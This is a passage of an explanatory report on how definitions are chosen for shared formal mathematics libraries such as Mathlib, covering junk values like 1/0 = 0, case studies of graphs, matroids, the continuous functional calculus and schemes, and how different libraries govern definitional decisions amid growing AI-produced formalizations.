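# Who should choose definitions and abstractions when AI curates shared formal libraries

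## Why definitions in a formal library have to be chosen

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or Mizar, is a program in which people write mathematics in a formal language exact enough for a computer to check every step. A small piece of code called the kernel does the checking, and it accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules of the logic. It matters little how large or buggy the rest of the system is, or whether the proof came from a professor, a student or an AI model, because the kernel checks the finished proof.

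Users of a proof assistant share a formal library, a collection of checked definitions and theorems, so that they don't have to prove everything from scratch. Several hundred people have built Mathlib, the main library for the proof assistant Lean. *Growing mathlib*, a set of seminar slides by Rothgang from Bonn, describes the usual routine. A user imports what they need from the library, writes a statement, proves it with the help of tactics (small programs that fill in routine steps), has Lean check the proof, and shares the result so that others can import it.

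Here is a definition in Lean, and a theorem about it:

```lean
def IsEven (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℕ, n = k + k

theorem even_add_even (m n : ℕ) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, rfl⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, rfl⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

In words, the definition is "A natural number n is even when there is a natural number k with n = k + k." The theorem is "If m and n are even, then m + n is even." Everything after the word `by` is the proof. It takes numbers a and b with m = a + a and n = b + b, uses a + b as the number whose double is m + n, and does the arithmetic with a tactic named `omega`.

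Suppose the author had typed n = k + k + 1 in the first line. Lean would accept that too, because it is a valid definition of an odd number and the kernel treats the name IsEven as only a label. The theorem would expose the mistake, since two odd numbers do not add up to an odd number and no proof would compile. But if the author had typed n = 4 * k, the same proof would compile unchanged, because two multiples of four add up to a multiple of four. The library would then contain a checked theorem about "even numbers" under a definition that excludes 2.

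In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote a two-line definition named FermatsLastTheorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. The definition compiles, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who attempted a proof would discover this error, but not one that made the statement trivially true. If an earlier file had redefined the power symbol so that every power equals 1, Fermat's Last Theorem would become 1 + 1 ≠ 1, and the kernel would accept a one-line proof of it.

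A better kernel would not help here. Lean has had a soundness bug, as Buzzard's Xena post mentions, so it makes sense to use other checkers as well. The Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"* lists several that accept all of Mathlib, the quickest in 63 seconds, but they would all also accept the definition of IsEven with the 4 in it.

### What "no ground truth" runs together

Avigad (2023) argues in *The design of mathematical language* that the rules of a formal system determine whether a formula is well formed and whether an inference is justified, but not which definitions are good. It does not follow that definitions have no ground truth and that choosing them is a matter of taste, because a definition can be good in at least three senses, and some are more open than others.

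One question is whether the definition is faithful, that is, whether it captures the informal concept it is named after. You can partly test this by checking examples (is 2 even?), proving theorems that ought to hold, or showing that the definition agrees with another that people already trust. Sometimes the test is a very big theorem. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the building blocks of finite groups, and in October 2026 the AI company Axiom released a Lean proof of it. The statement is in Tau Ceti, an AI-written Lean library, and depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. The Xena post argues that Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

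That is evidence that the definitions are correct, because if one sporadic group had been defined incorrectly, the list would probably have a gap and the theorem would be false. But it doesn't rule out errors that make the definition of a listed group too broad, since those would make "every finite simple group is on the list" easier to prove.

Proving more theorems cannot close the gap entirely either. In December 2025, Lean users argued on their chat server about Buzzard's suggestion that Mathlib should become a "canonical" source for every definition in use. The mathematician Timothy Chow replied that calling a formal definition correct means matching it with something informal, and no formal proof can establish that match (Chow 2025, in *Mathlib as a source of definitions*). For example, Lean has one formalization of the concept of a group and set theory has others. Proving them all equivalent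 requires a further theory in which to compare them, and that theory is another formal system. Chow added that when people call a statement formalizable, they usually mean only that it has a formal counterpart and that any correct proof of the original can be turned into a formal proof of the counterpart.

Buzzard saw little reason to care about the details of the underlying definition, because Sylow's theorems, which are basic results about finite groups, do not depend on them. That seems a sufficient answer for groups, and Chow conceded that there is seldom any real controversy. One exception is the definition of "consistency". The logician Sergei Artemov argues that the standard formal version is not what David Hilbert had in mind, and he uses a different reading to prove, inside ordinary arithmetic, that arithmetic is consistent. Most people would have thought Gödel's second incompleteness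 theorem ruled that out. Whether it does depends on whether a definition is faithful, which can't be settled by proving a lemma.

Informal words also often have several meanings. One participant in the thread pointed out that "proper map" has at least three inequivalent definitions, and another said much the same of "tree" and "polygon". Each formal version can be faithful to how some people use the word, but someone still has to choose which one gets the short name in the library.

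A definition is usable if the expected theorems follow from it without needless work, and the way to find out is to build on it. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (Gusakov, Nelson and Watt, 2025) describes a cycle of writing a definition, developing some theory on top of it, then going back to rewrite it. The paper calls this a stress test, which is needed because problems often become visible only once someone is deep in a proof. This process can settle whether a definition is usable, but it takes a lot of work and the answer tends to come late.

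Even when several definitions are all faithful and workable, someone still has to choose among them. One may be more general, another easier to read, and a third better suited to a particular group of users. Chow gives the example of the continuum hypothesis, a famous question about the sizes of infinite sets, which has several formulations that are equivalent if you assume the axiom of choice but not otherwise. When Chow raised this, a Lean user answered that Mathlib assumes the axiom of choice, so the difference disappears. That answer is reasonable, but it disadvantages people who work without the axiom, so it is also a decision about whom the library is for, which no theorem settles.

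### Equivalent definitions do not behave alike

Two provably equivalent definitions can require very different amounts of work in a proof assistant. On paper they are equally good, since whatever follows from one follows from the other.

Definitions have to be chosen partly because Lean, like other systems based on type theory, has two kinds of equality. Two expressions are definitionally equal when the system can check automatically, by computation, that they are the same, and propositionally equal when a user has to supply a proof. Avigad illustrates the problem with two column vectors of length 3. Stacking them gives a vector of length 3 + 3, and the system has to establish that 3 + 3 is 6 before it will multiply that vector by a matrix with six columns.

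A computer can check that two expressions are equal by evaluating them when they contain actual numbers, but it may not be able to when they contain variables. Gusakov and colleagues describe the case of graded rings, which are algebraic structures divided into numbered pieces, as polynomials are by degree. The product of an element of piece i and an element of piece j is in piece i + j. If x, y and z come from pieces i, j and k, then in the ordinary law (xy)z = x(yz) the left side is in piece (i + j) + k and the right side is in piece i + (j + k). Those indices are equal only propositionally, meaning that the equality needs a proof, so Lean rejects the law as ill-formed before anyone can try to prove it. The mathematicians who formalized graded rings tried several mathematically sound definitions before finding one in which this law caused little trouble.

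A library can keep all the equivalent versions of a definition and prove theorems that translate between them, but this scales badly. Mathlib does it in places, for example with separate definitions of a perfect field and a perfect ring, and lemmas that connect the two. Oliver Nash explained the problem in the same thread as Chow. A lemma with five assumptions, each of which can be stated in two equivalent ways, has 32 variants. If the library has only one of them, somebody who needs a particular variant has about a 3% chance of finding it. Otherwise they must first translate their assumptions one at a time.

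Settling on a single version can also produce odd definitions. Mathlib defines groups written with multiplication separately from groups written with addition, so the real numbers under addition are strictly an "additive group" there rather than a "group". The logician James Hanson gave this as a reason Mathlib could never be the canonical source of mathematical definitions, since no textbook would introduce groups that way. Hanson called the complaint philosophical and aesthetic, and agreed that people can do mathematics in Lean perfectly well.

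### Dividing by zero

The best-known dispute about a library definition concerns the value of 1/0, which ordinary mathematics leaves undefined. In Lean or Isabelle, a function that takes two real numbers and returns a real number has to return one for every pair of inputs, so library designers must either supply a value or give division a more complicated type. Several libraries, including Mathlib and the standard library of Isabelle/HOL, define 1/0 as 0. Lean users call this a junk value, meaning an arbitrary output for an input where the informal concept is undefined.

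Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, explains what the convention buys (Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*). Consider the law

(x + y)/z = x/z + y/z.

The rule (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z normally requires z to be nonzero. If a library defines anything divided by zero as zero, the rule also holds for z = 0, where it becomes 0 = 0 + 0, so the condition can be dropped. The rule (a/b)(c/d) = (ac)/(bd) also needs no condition, because both sides are zero if b or d is zero. But x/x = 1 still needs x to be nonzero, because 0/0 is now 0. You therefore have to show that a denominator is nonzero only when you use a theorem that requires it, not whenever you write a fraction.

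Division could instead take a third input, a proof that the denominator is not zero. AUTOMATH, a pioneering proof checker designed by N. G. de Bruijn, worked this way, and so does the proof assistant Agda, according to a message quoted by Mario (2015), in *Adventures in Formalization 4*. This avoids inventing a value for division by zero, but it is more tedious to use. In December 2025, Axel Boldt, who had just finished Lean's introductory textbook, objected to junk values (Boldt (2025), in *Division by zero; integrating non-integrable functions*). Jireh Loreaux suggested trying to write 1/((2/3) + (4/5)) with a division operator that requires proofs. This takes separate proofs that 3, 5 and the sum are not zero, and the third proof is about an expression that contains the first two proofs.

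Another possibility is a free logic, which lets one reason directly about whether a term has a value, but free logics have not become widely used. In a free logic, x = x fails whenever x is undefined, which Paulson finds less natural than giving x a junk value.

Defining 1/0 as 0 does not lead to a contradiction, though newcomers usually worry that it must. The schoolbook trick starts from 1 × 0 = 2 × 0 and cancels the zeros to get 1 = 2. In Lean, the cancellation theorem requires a proof that the cancelled number is not zero, and nobody can prove that 0 ≠ 0. Paulson calls the definition conservative, meaning that theorems that don't mention division are as safe as before, and those that do are true statements about a slightly different function, which equals x/y when y is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Rocq users defend the convention in *Division and Mod by 0* on similar grounds, adding that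 a proof about the extended function also covers the zero case and so verifies more than the conventional proof. Buzzard's 2020 post "Division by zero in type theory: a FAQ" covers the same topic, and people still link to it whenever the question comes up.

The better objection is that these conventions make statements easy to misread. Boldt would naturally conclude from a/b = 0 that a = 0, but in Lean b might be 0 instead. Mathlib also defines the integral of any function that has no integral as 0, and its change-of-variables formula equates two integrals without placing any condition on the function inside them. Boldt could not translate the formula back into ordinary mathematics, and asked whether one side could be zero because its integral did not exist while the other just happened to be zero. Sébastien Gouëzel agreed that this was the right question, and answered that a sanely written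 library should also have a theorem stating that one integral exists exactly when the other does. Mathlib has this theorem immediately before the formula, which settles the mathematical question, but a reader has to know to look for it.

Hanson gave a stranger example in the same thread. The Riemann zeta function is undefined at 1, but Mathlib's version has a value there because Mathlib defines 1/0 as 0. That value is ½(γ − log 4π), or about −0.98, where γ is Euler's constant. Someone had to calculate it to prove that it is not zero. If it had been zero, a seemingly correct statement of the Riemann hypothesis, that all zeros apart from the well-known trivial ones have real part ½, would have been false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. Mathlib's official statement explicitly excludes the point 1, which is unnecessary, but nobody could have known that without the calculation.

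Mathlib's defenders do not deny any of this. Loreaux called junk values "worth the downside of possible misinterpretation", and Riccardo Brasca said experience had shown the alternatives to be worse, including those that look better at first. They are probably right about the experience, but both sides accept the same theorems. They disagree about how much readability to give up in statements to make proofs easier to write. The convention benefits whoever writes the proofs, which was a sensible tradeoff while proving was the slow part.

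### The size of the problem in late 2026

Formal proofs can now be produced much faster. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) puts Mathlib at about 2.5 million lines in September 2026, after seven years of work, and the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* list 107,386 definitions, 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors. Axiom's proof of the classification of finite simple groups is about 43.1 million lines long, roughly seventeen times the length of Mathlib. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), it took 24 days, with engineers and mathematicians directing dozens of AI agents. In early November the company added a formalization of the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry, at some 16 million lines (Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*). Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in August, is about 13 million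 lines long and, by Anthropic's own account, not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. According to Asher, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem.

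## How human maintainers arrived at particular definitions

People who formalize mathematics by hand have sometimes spent years on a single definition. Contributors to Mathlib have described four such cases in enough detail to trace each step. In all four, they started from a mathematically correct definition and gave it up because the theorems they wanted to build on it became too hard to state or prove.

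### Graphs

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that join pairs of them. Mathlib's first definition dates from about 2020 and covers simple graphs, in which at most one edge joins any two vertices and no edge joins a vertex to itself. Gusakov and colleagues give it in current Lean syntax:

```lean
structure SimpleGraph (V : Type u) where
  Adj : V → V → Prop
  symm : Symmetric Adj
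  loopless : Irreflexive Adj
```

Here V is a type, which is roughly a collection of objects, except that in Lean every object belongs to exactly one type. `Adj v w` means that an edge joins v and w. The last two lines require that adjacency runs both ways and that no vertex is adjacent to itself. Everything in V is a vertex, so nobody has to prove that a given member of V is a vertex.

This design follows Mathlib's treatment of groups and an earlier graph library in Rocq. The vertex type could instead have gone inside the structure, next to `Adj`, but *Formalizing Hall's Marriage Theorem in Lean* (2021) points out that you would then have to ask whether two graphs' vertex types are equal before asking whether the graphs are equal, and that it tends to be impossible to prove in Lean that two types are different.

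The trouble starts when you delete a vertex. Suppose V has exactly four members, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and G is the square with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. Without vertex 4 there are three vertices left, so the new graph needs a type with three members. A function that deletes a vertex c could look like this:

```lean
def SimpleGraph.del {V : Type*} (G : SimpleGraph V) (c : V) :
    SimpleGraph {x : V // x ≠ c} where
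  Adj x y := G.Adj x.val y.val
  symm := fun _ _ h => G.symm h
  loopless := fun x h => G.loopless x.val h
```

Each member of the type `{x : V // x ≠ c}` is a pair containing a member x of V and a proof that x is not c. Deleting vertex 4 therefore replaces vertex 1 with the pair (1, a proof that 1 ≠ 4), from which `.val` recovers the original vertex. As a result, the path 1–2–3 in the smaller graph is not a path in G. To use it in G, one has to apply a conversion map and prove that the result is still a path.

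Now delete vertex 3 as well. If 4 went first, vertex 1 has become a pair whose first part is (1, a proof that 1 ≠ 4). If 3 went first, the inner proof is that 1 ≠ 3. The two results have different vertex types, so Lean rejects the equation

(G − 3) − 4 = (G − 4) − 3

as ill-formed, just as it rejected the associative law for graded rings. You can still construct an isomorphism between the two graphs, but then every path or vertex you care about has to travel along it.

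Mathlib has a partial workaround, a separate type called `Subgraph`, which records a set of vertices from V, so vertex 1 stays 1 inside a subgraph. But a `Subgraph` is not a `SimpleGraph`, so theorems about graphs don't apply to it until someone converts it, and the conversion turns the set of vertices back into a new type. Peter Nelson, who co-wrote the survey by Gusakov and colleagues, found roughly 500 lines in Mathlib about connected subgraphs that mostly repeated what the library already had about connected graphs.

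Contracting an edge, or merging its two ends into one vertex, causes similar problems. Graph theorists often prove results by contracting an edge and then applying induction to the smaller graph. In *non-simple graphs*, Beffara (2022) reported trying to prove Menger's theorem, a standard result about separate paths through a graph, partly to test `SimpleGraph`. The proof had to track paths through contractions, and Beffara got stuck.

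Beffara wanted a more permissive structure, and Lean users had been discussing one for some time. A multigraph allows several edges between the same two vertices, as well as loops, which join a vertex to itself. Miller (2020), in *multigraph definition*, suggested a definition that Ching-Tsun Chou had published in 1994 for the proof assistant HOL. It consists of vertices, edges and a set of links, each recording that an edge e runs from x to y. By January 2021 Miller had found that counting links doesn't always give the degree of a vertex, which is the number of edge ends that meet there. A loop should add 2 to the degree of its vertex, but it has only one link, whereas an ordinary edge has two, one for each direction. Miller posted five candidate definitions side by side and asked for others, along with test implementations of degree.

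Nelson proposed a different test, which was whether edges were easy to contract, and a sixth definition. It assigns to each vertex v and edge e a number inc(v, e), equal to 2 if e is a loop at v, 1 if v is one of two distinct ends of e, and 0 otherwise. The numbers for each edge add up to 2. The degree of v is then the sum of inc(v, e) over all edges, and for a finite graph the handshake theorem, that the degrees add up to twice the number of edges, follows by swapping the order of summation:

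Σᵥ Σₑ inc(v, e) = Σₑ Σᵥ inc(v, e) = Σₑ 2 = 2 × (number of edges).

Mathlib adopted none of these at the time. The question came up again in March 2025, when Cuijpers (2025), in *What kind of graphs are in Mathlib already?*, asked whether there was a reason not to have multigraphs. Nelson answered with a draft that kept the vertices as a set inside a larger type, and within a day had written out a version with the numbers inc(v, e), including the handshake theorem, in just over 200 lines. The definition that went into Mathlib that May has the vertex set but replaces the numbers with a relation that is simply true or false:

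```lean
structure Graph (α β : Type*) where
  vertexSet : Set α
  IsLink : β → α → α → Prop
  edgeSet : Set β := {e | ∃ x y, IsLink e x y}
  -- four conditions on these fields go here
```

`IsLink e x y` means that edge e joins x and y. The four conditions ensure that links run both ways, that an edge has only one pair of ends, that those ends are vertices, and that the edge set contains exactly the edges that have ends. Contributors also argued over the names, and Nelson (2025), in *Multigraph notation*, put the names to a poll after Miller pointed out that `Inc₂`, the original name for `IsLink`, had an awkward subscript.

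To see the difference, let α be the natural numbers and let the vertex set be {1, 2, 3, 4}, with the same square as before. Deletion now looks like this:

```lean
def Graph.del (G : Graph α β) (c : α) : Graph α β where
  vertexSet := G.vertexSet \ {c}
  IsLink e x y := G.IsLink e x y ∧ x ≠ c ∧ y ≠ c
  -- proofs of the remaining conditions go here
```

Deleting 4 leaves the vertex set {1, 2, 3}, and the result has the same type as G. Vertex 1 is still 1, and the path 1–2–3 needs no conversion. Deleting 3 and 4 in either order leaves the vertex set {1, 2} and the same edge, so (G − 3) − 4 = (G − 4) − 3 is a legitimate equation with a short proof.

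The drawback is that a natural number need not be a vertex. For example, 4 is still a natural number when it is no longer a vertex, and 17 never was a vertex. Theorems about vertices therefore often need the extra assumption that x is in the vertex set. `SimpleGraph` had avoided this, which is why, as Gusakov and colleagues explain, vertex sets were not the obvious choice at the start. They think vertex sets are worthwhile because they work smoothly with subgraphs, even if the automated proofs of membership sometimes fail.

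`IsLink` is very close to Chou's set of links, which Miller had suggested almost five years earlier. Gusakov and colleagues note the resemblance and say they reached their version independently, through work on matroids. So the main idea was already available in 2020, but the contributors did not yet have the experience that made them care about keeping every graph in one type.

The new definition has not ended the argument. In December 2025 Jakub Nowak objected in Cuijpers's thread that the definition has no natural way to contract an edge. When vertices 3 and 4 merge, someone has to decide whether to call the new vertex 3 or 4. You can avoid the choice by making the new vertex a class that contains both, but that changes the vertex type again. Buzzard pointed out that merging and then deleting would give a type that is isomorphic, but not equal, to the one you get by deleting first. Buzzard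 wrote that it almost seemed as if different uses needed different definitions of a graph, though that would go against Mathlib's principle of having one definition for everything. Nelson's student Jun Kwon was trying to support both kinds of contraction and called it "a bit of a headache".

### Matroids

Nelson's preference for sets inside a larger type came from matroids, which are an abstract version of linear independence. Among the vectors (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1) in the plane, any two are independent, but all three together are not. A base is an independent set that stops being independent when you add another element, so the bases here are the three pairs. The bases and the independent sets determine each other, since the independent sets are the subsets of bases and the bases are the largest independent sets.

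A matroid can be defined as a ground set with a family of independent subsets that obey certain axioms, or equivalently with a family of bases that obey different axioms. Several other definitions are also equivalent. *Matroids in lean* (Chen, 2018), an early attempt in Lean, formalized three textbook definitions and proved them equivalent.

Nelson's first design made the ground set a type, as `SimpleGraph` does with vertices. In *The design of matroids*, Nelson (2024) describes working that way for a long time and finding that even basic theorems about matroid minors required many isomorphisms. Johan Commelin then suggested making the ground set a set inside a larger type. When Nelson described this on the Lean chat server, Kim Morrison asked about a compromise in which the ground set E is still a set, but only subsets of E can be called independent or not. Nelson had looked into that too.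 Two matroids often have ground sets that are provably equal but not equal by definition. Under the compromise, their independence conditions would then have different types, and even comparing them would be painful.

The definition in Mathlib begins as follows:

```lean
structure Matroid (α : Type*) where
  E : Set α
  IsBase : Set α → Prop
  Indep : Set α → Prop
  indep_iff' : ∀ ⦃I⦄, Indep I ↔ ∃ B, IsBase B ∧ I ⊆ B
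  -- four further axioms
```

Mathematically, either `IsBase` or `Indep` is redundant, because the condition on the fourth line recovers the independent sets from the bases. The structure includes both for convenience. If it contained only bases, "independent" would mean "contained in some base" by definition, and somebody building a matroid out of vectors would need a theorem to connect that to linear independence. With both fields, the matroid's `Indep` can be defined as linear independence, and Lean can check this by unfolding the definition.

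The extra field requires an extra proof from anyone who builds a matroid, but Mathlib has constructors that handle it. You provide independent sets or bases and prove the usual axioms for them, and the constructor fills in the rest. Gusakov and colleagues say they don't expect people to use the definition directly. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026), a later project that builds on Mathlib's matroids, points readers to constructors for both textbook definitions on finite sets.

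The textbook axioms also had to change. Under one of them, if an independent set X has fewer elements than an independent set Y, you can add some element of Y to X and keep X independent. Comparing sizes doesn't work well for infinite sets, so Mathlib uses axioms from a 2013 paper on infinite matroids, which use maximal independent sets instead.

Keeping the ground set inside a larger type led to another hard choice. The closure of a set X contains everything in the ground set that depends on X. For vectors, that is every vector of the ground set in the span of X. But what is the closure of X if X has elements outside the ground set E? Nelson quickly ruled out the empty set, because adding an outside element to X would then make its closure shrink to nothing. That left two candidates:

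- Ignore the outside elements, so that cl(X) = cl(X ∩ E). The closure is then always contained in E.
- Keep them, so that cl(X) = cl(X ∩ E) ∪ X. The closure then always contains X, and Mathlib's general theory of closure operators applies.

Nelson had used the version that ignores elements outside E, but Commelin made a good case for keeping them. So Nelson converted a collection of about 20,000 lines to Commelin's version, which took several days and affected dozens of files. The general theory was useful, but proofs kept having to deal with the leftover elements X \ E, which mean nothing mathematically. Nelson decided to go back, but called the decision "a close thing".

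This is the best comparison in the four cases, because one person built both versions to support the same large body of theorems. It is still not quite fair, because Nelson had originally written those theorems for the version that won.

### The continuous functional calculus

You can apply the square root or the exponential function to a suitable matrix by diagonalizing it and applying the function to each eigenvalue. The continuous functional calculus extends this to C*-algebras, which behave like collections of complex matrices, possibly infinite ones. It defines an element f(a) of the algebra whenever a is a normal element (one that commutes with its adjoint, the analogue of the conjugate transpose) and f is continuous on the spectrum of a (the analogue of a matrix's eigenvalues).

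In *The continuous functional calculus in Lean*, Dedecker and Loreaux (2025) start from the textbook definition, which entered Mathlib in February 2023. This definition gives an isomorphism between the continuous functions on the spectrum of a and the smallest C*-algebra that contains a and the identity. They call it completely satisfying mathematically, but it was awkward to use. Before writing exp(a), you had to prove that exp is continuous, and before writing f(a + a), you might have to prove that a + a is normal. Even if you knew that a = b, you often couldn't replace a with b, because the type of f depended on the spectrum of a.

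The law that decided the matter was the composition property,

(g ∘ f)(a) = g(f(a)).

In the textbook version, g accepts only points in the spectrum of f(a), while f's type allows any complex number as output. To write g ∘ f, you need the theorem that the values of f lie in that spectrum, and then a modified copy of f whose type restricts its outputs to the spectrum. Adding a third function makes the expression even more complicated.

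Dedecker and Loreaux wrote a function `cfc` that accepts any f from ℂ to ℂ and any element a. It returns f(a) if a is normal and f is continuous on its spectrum, and the junk value 0 otherwise. The composition property becomes `cfc (g ∘ f) a = cfc g (cfc f a)`, and users prove that the functions are continuous when they apply it.

This function is less well behaved than the isomorphism. For example, let a be normal, f be discontinuous on its spectrum and g = 1 − f, which is discontinuous too. Then f + g is the constant function 1, so `cfc (f + g) a` is 1, but `cfc f a + cfc g a` is 0 + 0. Addition works only if you assume continuity, so Mathlib needs separate lemmas for addition, multiplication, norms and everything else that followed automatically from the isomorphism. Because of some of these inconveniences, the two kept to the textbook style in their initial designs, until Frédéric Dupuis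 suggested that the change was worth making anyway.

They also wanted the same theory for functions on the real numbers and on the nonnegative reals. Three copies would have been hard to maintain, so they looked for a single interface, and the paper goes through five versions of it:

1. Copying the textbook isomorphism turned out to be false for nonnegative reals. It would require every nonnegative continuous function on [0, 1] to be a limit of polynomials with nonnegative coefficients. Such polynomials never decrease, but 1 − x does.
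2. Asking for a structure-preserving map in place of an isomorphism fixed the mathematics. But this version still attached the map to a particular element a, which brought back the trouble with replacing a by b.
3. The next version treated the functional calculus as a property of the whole algebra, which says that every element satisfying a certain condition has such a map. The condition is being normal, self-adjoint or nonnegative, depending on the numbers in use.
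4. Mathlib deliberately gives matrices no default norm, so they did not count as a C*-algebra and the interface excluded them. Dedecker and Loreaux weakened the requirements to let them in.
5. For complex matrices, you can construct the map by diagonalizing or from the general theory. The results are provably equal but not equal by definition, which confuses Lean if it meets both. The final version therefore says only that a suitable map exists. Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal by definition, so the conflict disappears.

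Before they began, Dedecker and Loreaux decided that a design would be unsuitable if it made certain tasks exceedingly difficult: constructing square roots, splitting a self-adjoint element into positive and negative parts, applying functions to inverses, and covering matrices of real numbers. Because they set these tests in advance, their case for the final version is more convincing than a justification written afterwards. The neat sequence of versions they present is weaker evidence of how the design came about, because they say it is not a precise record of the development.

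### Schemes

Schemes are the basic spaces of modern algebraic geometry. Alexander Grothendieck's construction turns any commutative ring R into a space, Spec R, and a general scheme is made by gluing such spaces together. Each region of a scheme has its own ring of functions. For example, you can divide by an element f of R wherever f is nonzero, so the functions on that region of Spec R form the localisation R[1/f], the ring of fractions whose denominators are powers of f.

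Buzzard, Hughes and colleagues defined schemes three times, as they describe in *Schemes in Lean* (2021). Buzzard started in late 2017 with Chris Hughes and Kenny Lau, then first-year undergraduates. They constructed each localisation explicitly, as a set of fractions, and proved theorems about that construction. They completed the definition of a scheme, but the computer scientists in the Lean community were sceptical because an untested definition might contain an error. The computer scientists suggested proving a theorem about schemes to test the definition, and the group chose to prove that Spec R is a scheme.

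The group had proved a lemma about rings such as R[1/f][1/g], where you first allow division by f and then by g. They needed it for R[1/fg], where you allow division by the product straight away. The Stacks Project, which the group was following, deals with the key step in one line, but in Lean it took several hundred lines.

For example, take the integers with f = 2 and g = 3. The rings ℤ[1/6] and ℤ[1/2][1/3] both consist of the fractions whose denominators are products of 2s and 3s, and any mathematician would call them the same ring. But an element of ℤ[1/6] is built from a pair of integers, whereas an element of ℤ[1/2][1/3] is built from a pair of fractions, so in Lean they are two different rings with an isomorphism between them. In the literature, mathematicians call them "canonically" isomorphic and move on, but Lean has no notion of "canonical", so the group had to check by hand that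 all the relevant maps agreed.

Some proof assistants have a univalence axiom, under which isomorphic structures count as equal. Buzzard and colleagues argue that the axiom would not have saved them much effort. It would have let them replace one ring with the other, but they would still have had to prove that the maps between the rings matched, which was most of the work.

Amelia Livingston and Ramon Fernández Mir joined the project. The second version solved the problem by replacing *the* localisation of R with a condition for a ring T to be *a* localisation of R. ℤ[1/6] and ℤ[1/2][1/3] are both localisations of ℤ that allow division by 6, so a theorem about all such rings applies to both without any conversion.

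They still had to choose how to state the condition. One option was that T is isomorphic to the explicit construction. Another was the universal property, which describes T through its maps to all other rings. Neil Strickland proposed a third, for a map from R to T and a set S of permitted denominators:

- every element of S becomes invertible in T;
- every element of T is a fraction r/s, with r in R and s in S;
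- an element of R becomes 0 in T exactly when some element of S multiplies it to 0.

All three are equivalent, but the universal property is harder to use because it mentions every ring. For example, deriving Strickland's last condition from it means constructing a particular ring, proving that it is isomorphic to T, and then calculating in that ring. The group chose Strickland's version and was surprised by how easy the rest became. The old proof of the lemma used only the facts on Strickland's list, so it worked almost unchanged, and the definition of a scheme became hundreds of lines shorter. Buzzard later wrote in *Grothendieck's use of equality* (2024) that it took a while to understand that formalizing the lemma as stated in the literature was a mistake.

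The third version, from 2020, removed duplication. A sheaf assigns a ring of functions to each region, and the project had one definition for sheaves of sets and another for sheaves of rings, so people kept proving the same results twice. Scott Morrison's category theory library was by then mature enough to provide a single general definition. The group also stopped following the Stacks Project and took the sheaf on Spec R from Robin Hartshorne's textbook, which defines it in a way that makes it clear from the start that it is a sheaf. This was the version that entered Mathlib.

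*A Univalent Formalization of Constructive Affine Schemes* (2022) describes Mathlib's treatment of localisation as non-standard and Hartshorne's approach as inherently non-constructive. Mathematicians who accept an object only when they can construct it therefore can't use Hartshorne's approach.

### Testing a definition by building on it

All four cases went through the cycle of proposing, stress-testing and rewriting that Gusakov and colleagues describe. They advise choosing a definition and getting started, but writing everything on the assumption that the definition will change.

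Experienced contributors use simple tests that can reveal problems with a definition before anyone has proved a serious theorem about it. In the discussion of matroids, Miller suggested asking whether you can say simply, without juggling types, when two objects of the new kind are equal. When Nowak proposed another kind of graph, Nelson similarly asked how you would state (G − x) − y = (G − y) − x with it.

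These tests mostly showed whether a definition was usable. They exposed a mathematical mistake only once, in the draft of the functional calculus for nonnegative reals. Even the first definition of a scheme was equivalent to the usual one.

The choice of definition also depends on which theorems people try. Miller tested multigraph definitions on the degree of a loop, and Chou's links did badly. Nelson cared about minors, which made deletion and contraction important. Sébastien Gouëzel replied to Nelson that the graphs in Gouëzel's own work are always fixed, which makes it simpler for the vertices to be a type. Cuijpers likewise wondered whether fixed and changing structures need different definitions. None of them was wrong about their own mathematics, so whoever picks the test theorems has a lot of influence over which definition is chosen.

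These accounts were written by people whose definitions Mathlib adopted. Nelson helped to design both `Matroid` and `Graph`, and then helped to write the survey that presents them as case studies. The other two papers are by the designers of the functional calculus and of schemes. They are frank about their mistakes, but they picked cases in which a struggle led to something better. People have little reason to write a paper about a definition that worked the first time, or about a poor one that nobody has replaced.

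Most of the losing designs also never received as much work as the chosen ones. For example, Cuijpers suggested keeping the simpler definition of a graph and writing a tactic to handle the conversions. Nelson thought this might be possible, but replied that it would be hard even to specify what the tactic should cover, and that the trouble is often in the statements of theorems rather than in their proofs. Nelson has a lot of experience and the doubts were reasonable, but nobody in the discussion built the tactic to test them.

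We also can't tell from the four cases how often a definition needs this much revision. Buzzard and colleagues say that three attempts were unusual, and that they needed that many because they were beginners in 2017 with very little to guide them.

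## Who has had the final say in existing libraries

Anyone could join the public argument about graphs, but `Graph` entered Mathlib only when a maintainer approved it. Other libraries settle such questions differently. The table compares Mathlib with the Mizar Mathematical Library, Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs and Rocq's Mathematical Components. Anyone may propose a definition to any of the four.

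| Library | Who accepts a definition | Rival definitions of one concept | Who may change it later | How a dispute ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | A maintainer, often on a reviewer's recommendation | Reviewers discourage them | Anyone, with a maintainer's approval | Maintainers seek consensus; if they fail, an elected team picks a procedure |
| Mizar | The library committee, on referees' grades | The committee removes many but keeps useful ones | The committee, without waiting for the author | The head of the committee decides, usually after consulting its members |
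| Archive of Formal Proofs | The editors | Allowed | Mainly the entry's authors | Each side can publish its own entry |
| Mathematical Components | A small core team | Rare, because the structures form one hierarchy | The core team | The team has to agree |

Rothgang and five other Mathlib developers compare the libraries' sizes in a 2025 paper, also called *Growing Mathlib*. The Archive had 4.8 million lines, Mizar's library 3.7 million, Mathlib 1.9 million and Mathematical Components about 150,000. About half of the Archive's articles analyse particular algorithms, so Mizar's was arguably the largest library of mathematics proper.

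### How a definition gets into Mathlib

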